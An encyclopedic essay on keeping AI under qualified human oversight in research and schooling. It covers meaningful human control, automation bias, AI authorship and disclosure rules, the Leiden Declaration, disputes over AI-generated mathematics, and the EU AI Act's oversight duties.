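# Keeping AI as a tool under qualified human control in science and education

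## What it means to keep AI as a tool in qualified hands

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does much of the work in science and education that only trained people used to do, such as writing analysis code, summarising literature, drafting papers and marking essays. Under a common principle, AI should remain a tool used by people competent to judge its work. A chemist may let AI design an experiment, and a teacher may let it propose a grade, but someone able to judge the quality of the result should examine it before it is accepted.

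A tool is an AI system whose output takes effect only when a person has judged and adopted it, however much of the work the system did. A system that writes an entire paper is a tool if a scientist then goes through the paper and decides whether to submit it. Sorting scholarship applications into two piles is much less work, but a system that does this is not a tool if the second pile is thrown away unread. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026), a framework for training schoolteachers, builds on the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's 2020 point that automation and human control are separate dimensions, and that a system can have a lot of both. A school therefore has options besides banning AI or handing its judgement over to it.

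*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence that two Vatican departments issued with Pope Francis's approval, says people should use AI "only as a tool to complement human intelligence". Its main argument is moral. Only a human being decides freely and accepts the consequences, so "ultimate responsibility for decisions made using AI rests with the human decision-makers". This argument would hold however much the technology improved, because it depends on who can bear responsibility, not on who makes fewer mistakes. The note is fairly open to AI in education, accepting that it can give students tailored support and immediate feedback as long as this happens within an existing relationship between teacher and student.

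*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) similarly concludes that people should lead research, even though AI may be more accurate, less biased and more efficient than any scientist, because one aim of science is human understanding. *Transforming Science Learning Materials in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes educators the "final arbiters" of the quality of science teaching materials that AI helped to produce.

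By December 2026 the question has become pressing, because AI agents (systems that carry out many steps in a row without waiting for instructions) complete whole research tasks, and AI grades student work. A researcher who once did every step of an analysis may now see only the result. Scientists disagree about how much of this to resist. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (Ntampaka, Burke-Spolaor and colleagues, 2026) describes astronomers exploring language AI at every stage from hypothesis to manuscript. It also sketches four types of laboratory, all deliberate caricatures. The "High Leverage" type wants the most science from limited resources, and the things it would most readily give up are oversight and training.

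Statements of the principle specify who should decide, but they give much less detail on what a person must know and do for the decision to really be theirs. The most developed answer comes from the debate about autonomous weapons.

### From weapons to "meaningful human control"

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has launched them. Article 36, a British group concerned with the law of weapons, called in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British government policy, for a duty in international law to keep individual attacks under "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu report in *Human-controllable AI* (2025) that the phrase was central to United Nations talks on such weapons by 2014 and still has no universally accepted definition.

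In a later background paper for those talks, Article 36 (2016) derived the requirement from two premises. One is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The other is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not substantively control the attack. The word "meaningful" marks the threshold between pressing the button in this way and controlling the attack.

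Engineers speak of a "human in the loop" when a process cannot continue or finish without some human action. This describes only the person's place in the process, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give several reasons why it falls short of control. The person may be able to influence one part of the process while the morally important part lies elsewhere. They may lack the information or the options to do anything except approve. They may have real power to intervene but misjudge what the system can do, or be unable to react properly in the circumstances. An institution cannot fix this just by declaring someone responsible. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so a rule that names someone as responsible without giving them these is unfair and may also fail in court.

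UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, noticed that people were calling for human control without saying whether they meant control over a weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. Article 36 had insisted on control over each attack because the laws of war require a human judgement about each one. It worried that autonomy would stretch the meaning of "an attack" until one approval covered a long series of strikes. The same can happen in peaceful work. A teacher who approves a class's thirty essay grades with one click has made a single decision about the batch, and probably hasn't judged each essay.

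### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, wanted to prevent responsibility gaps. A responsibility gap occurs when a system does harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it, because nobody had the right kind of control over what the system did.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a phobia may fail the first condition because they see an excellent reason to leave the house but can't act on it. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons but fail the second condition, because the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act,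 and adapt each condition to the whole arrangement of people and machines. Both conditions are necessary for meaningful human control.

**Tracking** requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons or standards. The counterfactual test for this, taken from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is whether the system would have behaved differently in the corresponding way if the facts or reasons had been different. For example, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and sorted new pictures without error. But it was responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Correct outputs therefore do not establish tracking, since they may depend on something irrelevant that happens to accompany the right answers.

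The relevant reasons need not be those of the person operating the system. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the traffic rules that a society has adopted, and perhaps not one driver's unusual interpretation of them.

**Tracing** is the condition that an outcome can be followed back to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. This person need not be doing anything at the crucial moment. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible action when the crash happens, but is still responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. The same person must have both kinds of understanding, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where no one does. A weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that commanders will make the important decisions. The commanders accept that the decisions are theirs but overrate the weapon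 because they lack training. This leaves a responsibility gap even though nobody intends any misuse.

A person can have meaningful control over a weapon and still use it wrongly. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions, which is why a court can convict that commander. A person can also have control without operating the weapon directly. Some critics of autonomous weapons demand a human decision shortly before every attack, but the legal scholar Mark Roorda has replied that careful planning under existing NATO targeting procedures can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but they doubt that current procedures secure it, because a rule requiring commanders to understand a complicated weapon does not ensure that they do.

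This dispute matters for the principle because being a tool is a stricter standard than being under meaningful human control. A language department might test a system for scoring vocabulary quizzes, learn its error rate, appoint someone to answer for it, and then let it run without anyone looking at individual scores. The system could meet both the tracking and tracing conditions, but it would not be a tool, because its scores would take effect without anyone judging them. Anyone who wants the stricter standard has to explain what approving each output adds. One reason, from Article 36, is that the longer and more widely a system operates by itself, the less anyone can predict what it will encounter. That reason is strong for an agent working by itself on a research project for a week, but it seems weak for vocabulary quizzes.

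### Control in science

Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, applies the two conditions, tracking and tracing, to research and calls this "epistemic control". The methodological standards of a discipline replace moral reasons. Scientists may control an instrument, an experimental system, a method or an entire project. Tracking means that whatever they control responds to the standards that the relevant scientists accept. Tracing means that at least one scientist can explain, in terms of those standards, how it works and how it arrived at its result.

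Ratti's example is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), the standard way of copying a stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect. Heat separates the two strands of the DNA (denaturation). Short pieces of DNA called primers attach to the separated strands (annealing), and an enzyme extends them into new strands (elongation). The laboratory then measures the product (detection). Tracking holds if each step meets biologists' current standards and benchmarks. Tracing holds if a biologist can explain how the result came about, using criteria that other biologists accept. When a result looks odd, that biologist can go back through the steps and check, for example, whether the primers attached in the wrong place.

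A neural network that labels medical images as showing cancer or not may be relying on non-medical information that somebody accidentally left in the images, as in the snow problem. Ratti argues that tracking does not hold if scientists cannot establish that the outputs align with the standards of their field. Anyone who claims control must therefore demonstrate this alignment, and a good score on a test set is not enough to do so.

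In this account, control is a matter of degree, and it grows as the two conditions are more fully met. In Ratti's example from psychiatry, when a psychiatrist helps choose the variables a program will use, such as the thickness of the brain's cortex, colleagues can ask why a variable is there and get a psychiatric answer. This is much harder when the network constructs its own variables from the raw image. Scientists can still keep control over other parts of the work, and Ratti uses this point to answer the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who argued that machine learning pushes scientists out of the centre of science. A high degree of control makes the faults of a bad method easier to find, but it does not make the method good.

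If control comes in degrees, someone has to decide how much is enough, and neither account gives a general threshold. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect the threshold to depend on the purpose. For example, a robot in a hospital should respond to a person's distress more readily than one in a shop.

### A grade that nobody read

The two conditions also apply to teaching. Suppose a history teacher has thirty essays to grade. The school's AI system compares each essay with the published marking criteria and proposes a mark out of twenty with a short comment. The teacher signs all thirty without reading them. One student, who got eleven, appeals and asks what was wrong with the argument.

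Nobody at the school can yet say whether tracking holds. They could test it by changing the essay and having the system mark it again, using the school's own criteria. It would be evidence of tracking if the mark rose when the argument improved but the length and style stayed the same, and if it didn't change when the same argument was made in fewer words. Without such evidence, the eleven may reflect either the quality of the argument or the length of the essay, as the wolf program reflected snow.

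Tracing fails more clearly. The teacher cannot explain the mark because she has not read the essay. She knows that the student will hold her responsible, which is half of what tracing requires, but she does not know where the system is weak. Suppose the engineers who built it know that it undervalues unusual arguments, and assume that a teacher reads every essay before a grade counts. Then understanding of the system and the sense of responsibility are split between the engineers and the teacher, as they were between the programmers and the commanders.

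Who is responsible depends on the details. If the teacher knew about the weakness, had a free afternoon and signed anyway, she is like the drunk driver, and her responsibility goes back to the moment she signed. She was negligent, so there is no responsibility gap. If the school gave her one hour for thirty essays and assured her that the system was reliable, responsibility may lie instead with whoever made that arrangement, such as a head teacher who understood the system and accepted the risk. If the head teacher knew no more about the system than she did, nobody is responsible.

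To fix this, the teacher has to read the essay against the criteria, be free to change the mark, and give the student reasons that she can defend herself. The school has to tell her where the system tends to fail and give her time to read. A more accurate system would improve tracking but leave her just as unable to explain the mark. Giving the student the system's comment would not help either, unless the teacher had first checked it against the essay. Reading the essay after the appeal fixes only one grade, and the twenty-nine students who did not complain still have marks that no person can justify. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* reserves "consequential decisions" for the teacher, and a grade that goes on a student's record is surely one of them.

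### What makes a person qualified

A qualified person can judge the task without the AI, knows how the AI tends to fail, and has the authority and time to reject its output. People often meet only one or two of these requirements. For example, an experienced historian may know nothing about the weaknesses of a grading system, while the engineer who built it may know them all but be unable to tell a good history essay from one that is merely fluent. A teaching assistant may know both the subject and the system, but have only two minutes for each essay and a supervisor who discourages changing marks.

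Article 36 asks for similar things from military commanders. They need accurate information about the outcome they seek, the technology and the context in which they will use it. They must be able to exercise their judgement in time, and to intervene later if the system runs for long, and they must work within a structure that holds people to account. The requirement to know the technology is more demanding than it looks. The former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, listed what a general would have to weigh before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, how much supervision the mission needs, whether the staff could switch it off at once and whether an enemy could tamper with its software. A professor who sets an AI agent to work on a laboratory's data faces less deadly risks but may have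 as many questions to consider.

Some of this work should be done before the task begins. Van den Hoven argues that pilots must check, or have others check, whether the cockpit systems will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips this check and later finds the system blocking the right manoeuvre may be responsible for being in that position. Designers must not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult. By the same reasoning, a researcher who adopts an agent that leaves no usable record of its steps has made an important choice about control before any results appear.

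Whether someone is qualified depends on the task. A crystallographer who can judge a proposed protein structure may be unable to judge the statistics in the same paper. A student learning to write historical arguments is not yet qualified to judge them, because they cannot do so reliably, and much of schooling consists of helping students become qualified.

### How qualified people still go wrong

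Someone can meet every requirement and still let an error through because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. The term comes from psychologists' research in the 1990s on how pilots worked with automated cockpit aids.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is following an automated recommendation that is wrong, as when a teacher reads an essay that deserves a mark of fifteen but enters eleven because the system proposed it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a scientist who would have spotted duplicated measurements in an unprocessed table may never look for them if a data-cleaning program gives no warning. Errors of omission are harder to guard against because there is no recommendation to disagree with.

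Anchoring is the influence of a first figure or answer on a later judgement. A teacher who sees a machine's proposed mark of eleven, disagrees and settles on thirteen may think she has judged independently, although she would have given fifteen had she seen no number. This can happen even if she does not trust the machine, and a colleague's pencilled eleven could have the same effect. Reducing excessive trust in machines may therefore not reduce anchoring.

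The opposite failing is under-reliance, which means giving a system's output less weight than its accuracy deserves. Suppose the teacher sees the system give one absurd grade and from then on overrules it whenever a mark surprises her. If the system was right about most of those essays, she is now replacing correct marks with wrong ones, even though she reads every essay and her control looks exemplary to an observer.

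## The view that a competent person must answer for every result

When a published result turns out to be wrong, people need someone to turn to. They may want an explanation or a retraction, and if the author was careless, they may want the author penalized. One argument for keeping AI as a tool is therefore that every result should have a person who can answer for it, and that an AI system cannot be that person, however good its work becomes.

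### Why an AI system cannot answer for its work

A scientist who signs a paper risks a retraction, a university investigation, and the loss of colleagues' trust. A biologist who expects to defend a figure will therefore probably check it once more before submitting. An AI system has no career to protect. A reader commenting on *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post on the mathematician Michael Harris's blog Silicon Reckoner, argued that accountability means something only if it can make a difference, and that it makes none to software on a server. Developers do retrain models that make mistakes, but then the developers are responding to the error, and they usually had no part in the decision to publish.

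An author's name also helps readers decide what to trust, since nobody can repeat every experiment they rely on. A chemist with thirty years of sound results risks that reputation with each new paper. An AI model's name is much less informative, because thousands of people may use the same model and they vary widely in how carefully they check its output. This matters more as papers become easier to produce. Editors of mathematics journals already receive more AI proofs than they can vet, according to Scientific American.

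Current AI systems can answer technical questions about a proof, sometimes better than the person who asked for it, so supporters of this view are only partly right when they also say that an AI cannot answer a challenge. But an AI cannot take responsibility for its answers. It has no standing to retract a paper, and it will not appear before a misconduct committee a year later to answer questions about the flaw.

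This view does not limit how much of the work an AI may do. Denmark's culture minister told an entrepreneur who had used AI on his autobiography that he had not written it himself. Bjerre (2026) disagrees with her in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, arguing that an author is the person who can answer for a text and need not be its only origin. For Bjerre, the harm begins when sharing the work with a machine erodes someone's capacity to understand, evaluate, redirect and answer for it.

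These arguments show that the AI cannot answer for a result, but not that a person must do so instead of a company. A company can lose money and reputation, and a court can order it to pay damages. To require a named person, the view also needs the premise that somebody must understand the result well enough to defend it. This premise is close to the tracing condition. The difference between a company and a person began to matter in practice in 2026, when AI companies began publishing major results in mathematics.

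### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians have set out this view in some detail in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). The declaration grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025, and a working group of sixteen people then drafted it over eight months. The International Mathematical Union (IMU), the discipline's worldwide body, endorsed it on the day it appeared, 2 June 2026, in a circular by its secretary general (Sorger, 2026, *The IMU endorses the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*). More than 2,600 people have signed the declaration.

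Under the Declaration, responsibility for published work that used automated techniques "remains exclusively with the human authors". They answer for whether the arguments are correct and adequate, and whether the citations of earlier work are complete and accurate. Language models often reproduce ideas from the papers they were trained on without citing them, so the authors have to look for the sources themselves. If they cannot find a satisfactory attribution, they should say so in the paper.

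Authors should also include a section disclosing the tools and computing resources they used, including proof assistants and other mathematical software as well as language models. Reviewers who use AI should say how, and take responsibility for any significant recommendation they make. The working group recommends this because AI can produce wrong arguments that are hard to tell from real proofs. Disclosing which parts of the work were done by machine helps reviewers know where to look for errors.

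The Declaration also reserves credit for people, which does not follow from its rule on responsibility. An expert who checks a stranger's proof and vouches for it takes on some responsibility but did not discover the proof. The working group reserves credit for people because mathematicians hire, fund and promote each other according to who proved what, and because crediting a machine can hide the many people whose earlier work made the result possible.

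### Authorship and disclosure rules

Most journals had already reached a similar position. In 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises publishers, and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors both excluded AI from authorship and told researchers to declare its use (He and Bu, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, 2025). COPE reasoned that AI tools cannot take responsibility for a paper (quoted in Computational Complexity, *Authorship in the AI Age*, 2026).

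The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large publisher of computer science, has a stricter rule, which Silicon Reckoner reproduces. Every author must be an identifiable human being who made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for all of the content. The ACM does not allow collective authorship, so a company cannot be an author either. Read strictly, the rule could leave a paper with no eligible author if its proof was produced entirely by an AI, because the people who checked the proof may not have contributed enough to qualify.

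The European Commission's *Living Guidelines on the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Research*, first issued in 2024, make much the same argument as COPE, that authorship implies agency and responsibility and so belongs to human researchers. The guidelines, which are not binding, call for disclosure when AI was used substantially, for example to interpret data or develop a hypothesis, but not when it only helped with wording. They also advise researchers against substantial use of AI in peer review and in judging funding proposals.

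Funders also care about whose ideas they are paying for. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health has not counted a grant application as the applicant's own original work if AI substantially developed it. A journal following COPE's advice might accept a paper developed this way, as long as its human authors declared the AI's role and took responsibility for the contents.

Rules requiring authors to disclose AI use have been much easier to adopt than to enforce. He and Bu examined the policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI outright, 2 allowed it without requiring disclosure, and 1,529 had no identifiable policy. They searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, about one in a thousand, disclosed using AI for writing. In the first quarter of 2025, about forty papers showed statistical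 signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. AI use grew just as fast in journals with policies as in those without.

That ratio probably overstates the misconduct. He and Bu could not distinguish papers that AI had polished from papers it had largely written, and many authors may have thought polishing too trivial to mention. Their data also end in mid-2025, and mathematicians at least have since become much more open. In an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, Abrishami found that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

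Washington University in St. Louis' *The Disclosure Tax* describes mathematicians who use AI every day and recommend it to colleagues, but hesitate to say so in a paper because readers might judge them for it. If authors who disclose their AI use are judged more harshly than those who hide it, a voluntary rule will tend to reward hiding it. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, therefore wants journals and conferences to make detailed disclosure compulsory. His essay opens by disclosing that he used a named OpenAI model to find examples and legal precedents, to remind him of words he could only define, and to help with the bibliography, and that he wrote all the text himself. Readers learn much more from this than from a statement that the author "used AI". But even a good disclosure doesn't show that a competent person checked what the AI did.

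### The dispute over credit

AI companies have not settled on one way of signing their results. Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett report in *What does generative AI mean for science?* that four theoretical physicists posted a paper in February 2026 with a fifth author, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, whom they listed "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2. In May, OpenAI released a paper on a problem of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, and listed only "OpenAI" as the author. After Lance Fortnow and William Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity mentioned the staff who prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result and that nobody should single out the people at the end of the process.

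Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) that OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

When OpenAI released ten AI-generated results in August 2026, it argued in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that claiming human authorship of a proof that an AI generated entirely would misrepresent both the system's contribution and human intellectual work. The company takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs but does not claim to have thought of the arguments. This is a reasonable point about honesty, because a mathematician who signed such a proof as its discoverer would mislead any hiring committee that read the paper.

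Others found the arrangement less honest than it looked. Silicon Reckoner quotes a drafter of the Leiden Declaration who called it "very clever and extremely political" for OpenAI to take all the responsibility and none of the credit. Harris, who also helped draft the Declaration, concedes that reserving authorship for humans is a political choice that no definition of "author" requires. But the ACM has made the same choice, so OpenAI would have to name human authors to publish these papers in an ACM journal.

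Complaints about two of the ten results soon tested what OpenAI's acceptance of responsibility covered. One result improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in very high dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University complained that the proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper he had written with a collaborator, and that the AI had presented the argument as its own. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* also quotes Francesco Fournier-Facio, a Cambridge mathematician with a similar complaint about another result. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier work in the paper, but he blamed the company's publicity for ignoring that work. OpenAI corrected the announcement and promised small updates to the paper.

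The complaints in this dispute were about attribution. Nobody said the proofs were wrong, and OpenAI had accepted responsibility for their correctness. The Leiden Declaration places attribution under the same responsibility. A spokesperson answered publicly for the company. A human author would have had to explain personally why the 2016 paper was missing, and might have read more widely beforehand to avoid that. This seems to be the best argument for wanting a named person even when a solvent company has promised to take responsibility for the work.

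Anthropic's practice raises the opposite problem, because a paper by Claude lists no author who can answer for it. In August 2026 Claude showed that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed, lie where all of them would if the Riemann hypothesis were true. The previous record was 41.6%. The employee who prompted Claude was not a mathematician and mostly sent encouragement. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then studied and validated the paper. Readers therefore had two competent people to ask, but they had to learn this from the announcement.

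Yates (2026) reports in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that when Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in November, he said in the first person that he had discovered it "working with Claude". He thus identified himself as a person who can answer questions about the proof, while acknowledging the AI's involvement.

A commenter on Silicon Reckoner proposed listing an AI as a co-author that bears no responsibility, since the ACM already makes every human author responsible for the whole paper. Another insisted that whoever takes the blame for a publication's faults should also get the credit for its merits. The first proposal fits the facts better, because whoever vouches for a result may not have found it, and a paper's first page can truthfully state who did each.

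Alpöge put his proof into Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before. Yates points out that experts must still confirm that the theorem Lean checked is the one the paper announces. They can do that without following the whole argument, so someone could vouch for the truth of a theorem while having little idea why it is true. If understanding the proof also matters, responsibility alone does not explain why.

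### The teaching profession's version

Teachers make a related argument about grades. Doucet (2026) wrote *Teaching, AI, and the Human Core of Education* for Education International, a federation of unions that represents more than 33 million education employees. He wants AI to amplify teachers' judgement, not replace it. By judgement he means knowing what a particular student needs, when, and how to provide it, and he thinks the teachers with the most judgement are also best able to use AI well.

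Doucet argues that because an AI can now write a student's essay, the essay alone no longer shows what the student has learned. Teachers need to combine it with what they observe in class and what the student says when asked about the work. A system given only the essay lacks most of this evidence, while a teacher who has it can tell a parent why the grade is fair. This part of the argument may weaken with time, since an AI tutor that works with the student every day would also have a good deal of this evidence.

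The case for holding a person responsible is in one way stronger in schools than in research, because students cannot ignore a grade as readers can ignore a paper they distrust until somebody confirms the result. Students also usually have no say in whether a machine helps to set the grade.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, turns parts of this view into legal duties for systems that it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists the uses that count. In education these are:

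- deciding who gets into an institution, or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer what a student learns next
- assessing what level of education someone should receive or can have access to
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

A system that proposes marks for history essays evaluates learning outcomes, so it would normally be high-risk. Article 6 exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for an assessment, unless they profile people. The Act's preamble gives the example of a program that checks a teacher's marks afterwards and flags any that depart from the teacher's usual pattern. A program that proposes the mark beforehand is much harder to exempt, because it can easily influence the decision. For borderline cases, Article 6 requires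 the Commission to issue guidelines with practical examples of uses that are and are not high-risk.

Article 14 is mainly addressed to the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
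- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 requires the deployer, in this case the school, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. This is close to the definition of a qualified person, except that it doesn't mention time. A school could argue that it had supported a teacher by sending her on a course, even if she had only two minutes for each essay. The school must also tell students when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

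The Act still requires less than keeping AI as a tool. Under Article 14, an overseer must be able to reject an output, but generally no one has to judge each output before it takes effect. An exception applies when a system identifies someone by their face or other bodily features. Two competent people must then normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 14 has no comparable rule for grades or admissions. Overseers can also be aware of automation bias without resisting it, and experiments are needed to find out whether they catch errors.

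Research mostly falls outside these rules. Article 2 exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A general chatbot is not exempt, because it serves many other purposes, but using one to analyse laboratory data is not on the Annex III list. A chemist who publishes an AI's analysis without reading it therefore breaks no oversight duty in the Act, although a journal may object. Schools have less freedom, because if a school makes a general chatbot its official marker of essays, Article 25 may treat the school as the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow.

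None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them until 2 December 2027. Until then, a European school that wants competent oversight of AI grading has to arrange it on its own initiative or under other rules.

### When a signature only moves the blame

Making a person sign for a result can put the blame on someone who had little control over it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studied accidents with automated systems, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that this often happens to the nearest human operator when a system fails. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

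If the staff handbook said that teachers make the final decision on every mark, the teacher who had one hour to grade thirty essays would become a crumple zone, blamed for mistakes they had no time to catch. A doctoral student could be in the same position if a supervisor expects a paper every month and an AI agent does analyses that the student has no time to check. As first author, the student would be the first to suffer professionally if the data turned out to be wrong.

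Besides being unfair, always blaming the person who signs gives the people who could prevent the next error less reason to do so. The vendor can leave a known weakness in the system, and the head teacher can leave the timetable as it is. A rule intended to make results more reliable could then make them less reliable, even though the records show a responsible person for every decision.

Defenders of the view can reply that it never justified this kind of signature. Holding someone responsible is fair only if they could really refuse, which is the same reason Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave against simply declaring someone responsible. The teacher needs time and knowledge of the system's weaknesses, but she also needs to be able to mark the essays herself if she doesn't trust the system, and to refuse it without damaging her career. Otherwise the blame belongs with whoever denied her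 that choice. One practical test is how often anyone at the school has rejected the system's marks and what happened to them afterwards.

The reply works better for authors than for teachers. A senior scientist who does not trust a result can usually take their name off the paper and lose little more than one publication, but teachers cannot so easily decline to grade a class. Doucet cites a United Nations panel on the teaching profession, which concluded that teachers cannot exercise meaningful professional judgement without autonomy, decent working conditions and a voice in the decisions that shape their work. He also cites a projected shortage of nearly 44 million teachers by 2030, which is worst in the school systems already under the most strain. Those schools will have the strongest reasons to let AI do the marking and the least teacher time to check it.

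Many teachers may not know what they are allowed to refuse. Doucet quotes figures from Stanford University's AI Index showing that only half of American schools have a policy on AI, and that 6% of teachers say the policies are clear. A school without a clear policy can still name a teacher as responsible for every grade, but it would be hard to defend blaming her for the AI's errors.

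## The view that science and schooling exist for human understanding

When a mathematician vouches for a computer-checked proof without knowing why the theorem is true, readers have a correct result and someone accountable for it. People who think science exists for human understanding would say that the most important thing, understanding, is still missing, even if the AI never makes a mistake.

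Hoda Heidari and Aydin Mohseni, who work on machine learning and philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University, defend this view in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. They imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly but never explains why its answers are right. It might supply a vaccine against a new virus, or the structure of a protein that nobody has imaged. They think people should use the answers, but that someone would still have to choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers. Nobody could explain why the vaccine worked, and research would stop if the oracle stopped answering.

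### An argument that does not depend on AI's mistakes

Many arguments for human control are based on the errors AI makes now, so they weaken as those errors become rarer. Heidari and Mohseni avoid this problem by assuming that AI outperforms human researchers at the core tasks of science. They assume only that AI is more competent, and an AI could be better at biology than every biologist and still not pursue what people want.

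On this view, one indispensable aim of science is durable collective human understanding, a community's shared grasp of how and why the world works. Understanding requires more than knowledge. A patient can know from a reliable doctor that a drug works, but to understand why it works, the patient has to grasp the reason personally. The understanding is collective because no one physicist has to grasp all of physics, as long as physicists together do. It is durable only if each generation passes on the ability to understand, which an archive of correct results cannot do by itself.

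Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into three dimensions. Comprehension is the ability to explain a claim, along with its assumptions, methods and limitations. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge the claim and, if necessary, reject it. Capability retention is the community's ability to keep using the skills involved without depending wholly on a particular AI system. They expect comprehension to survive heavy use of AI fairly often, and the other two to suffer first. For example, a group of astronomers could explain an AI's analysis of a star's spectrum but still miss a flaw in it, or be unable to repeat it after the company withdraws the model.

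Heidari and Mohseni think human understanding matters even when the results are right. They think it is valuable in itself, as an achievement. They also think a society needs it to notice and correct failures, including failures of its AI systems. An AI that has been accurate so far may not be accurate in a new area, and people cannot check whether it is by relying entirely on the same AI. Finally, a society governs itself only if its members can contest what others do in their name, and they must understand those actions to contest them.

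The practical argument about catching failures will persuade the most people, but better technology could weaken it. Heidari and Mohseni concede that it would count for less if someone aligned AI with human aims and could prove it. The case would then rest on the value of understanding and self-government. Someone who only wants cures and safe bridges could accept all their factual claims and still reject the conclusion.

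### When scientists may hand work to an AI

Heidari and Mohseni turn the principle into a two-part test, and a use of AI must pass both parts. Under the first, human understanding, scientists may delegate a task only if their community can still understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and will keep the skills to do so. Under the second, human direction, only accountable people may judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human purposes. The public and its institutions should set the goals and uses of research, while researchers decide on hypotheses, methods and interpretations.

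The test can permit extensive help from AI. Heidari and Mohseni disclose at the end of their paper that the test's wording came from suggestions by Anthropic's Claude, which Heidari adopted with minor changes. Claude also drafted some passages from points they supplied. By their standard, this is acceptable if they can explain and defend the text without Claude, which matters more to them than who first wrote a sentence.

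In another way, Heidari and Mohseni's test requires more than keeping AI as a tool. A laboratory could have a qualified person judge every output before it takes effect and still train no one to replace that person. Each decision would be under proper control, but the laboratory would already fail the test because in twenty years nobody would be left who could make those decisions.

### Verified and understood findings

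Heidari and Mohseni call a claim a verified finding when someone has checked it by methods the field accepts, such as replication or formal proof. It becomes an understood finding when members of the field can also explain, defend and contest it. Verified findings are useful, and people may act on them. Doctors, for example, used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it worked.

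Mathematics now has many findings that are verified but not understood. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The model had tried roughly 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI also published Lean versions of many of the proofs.

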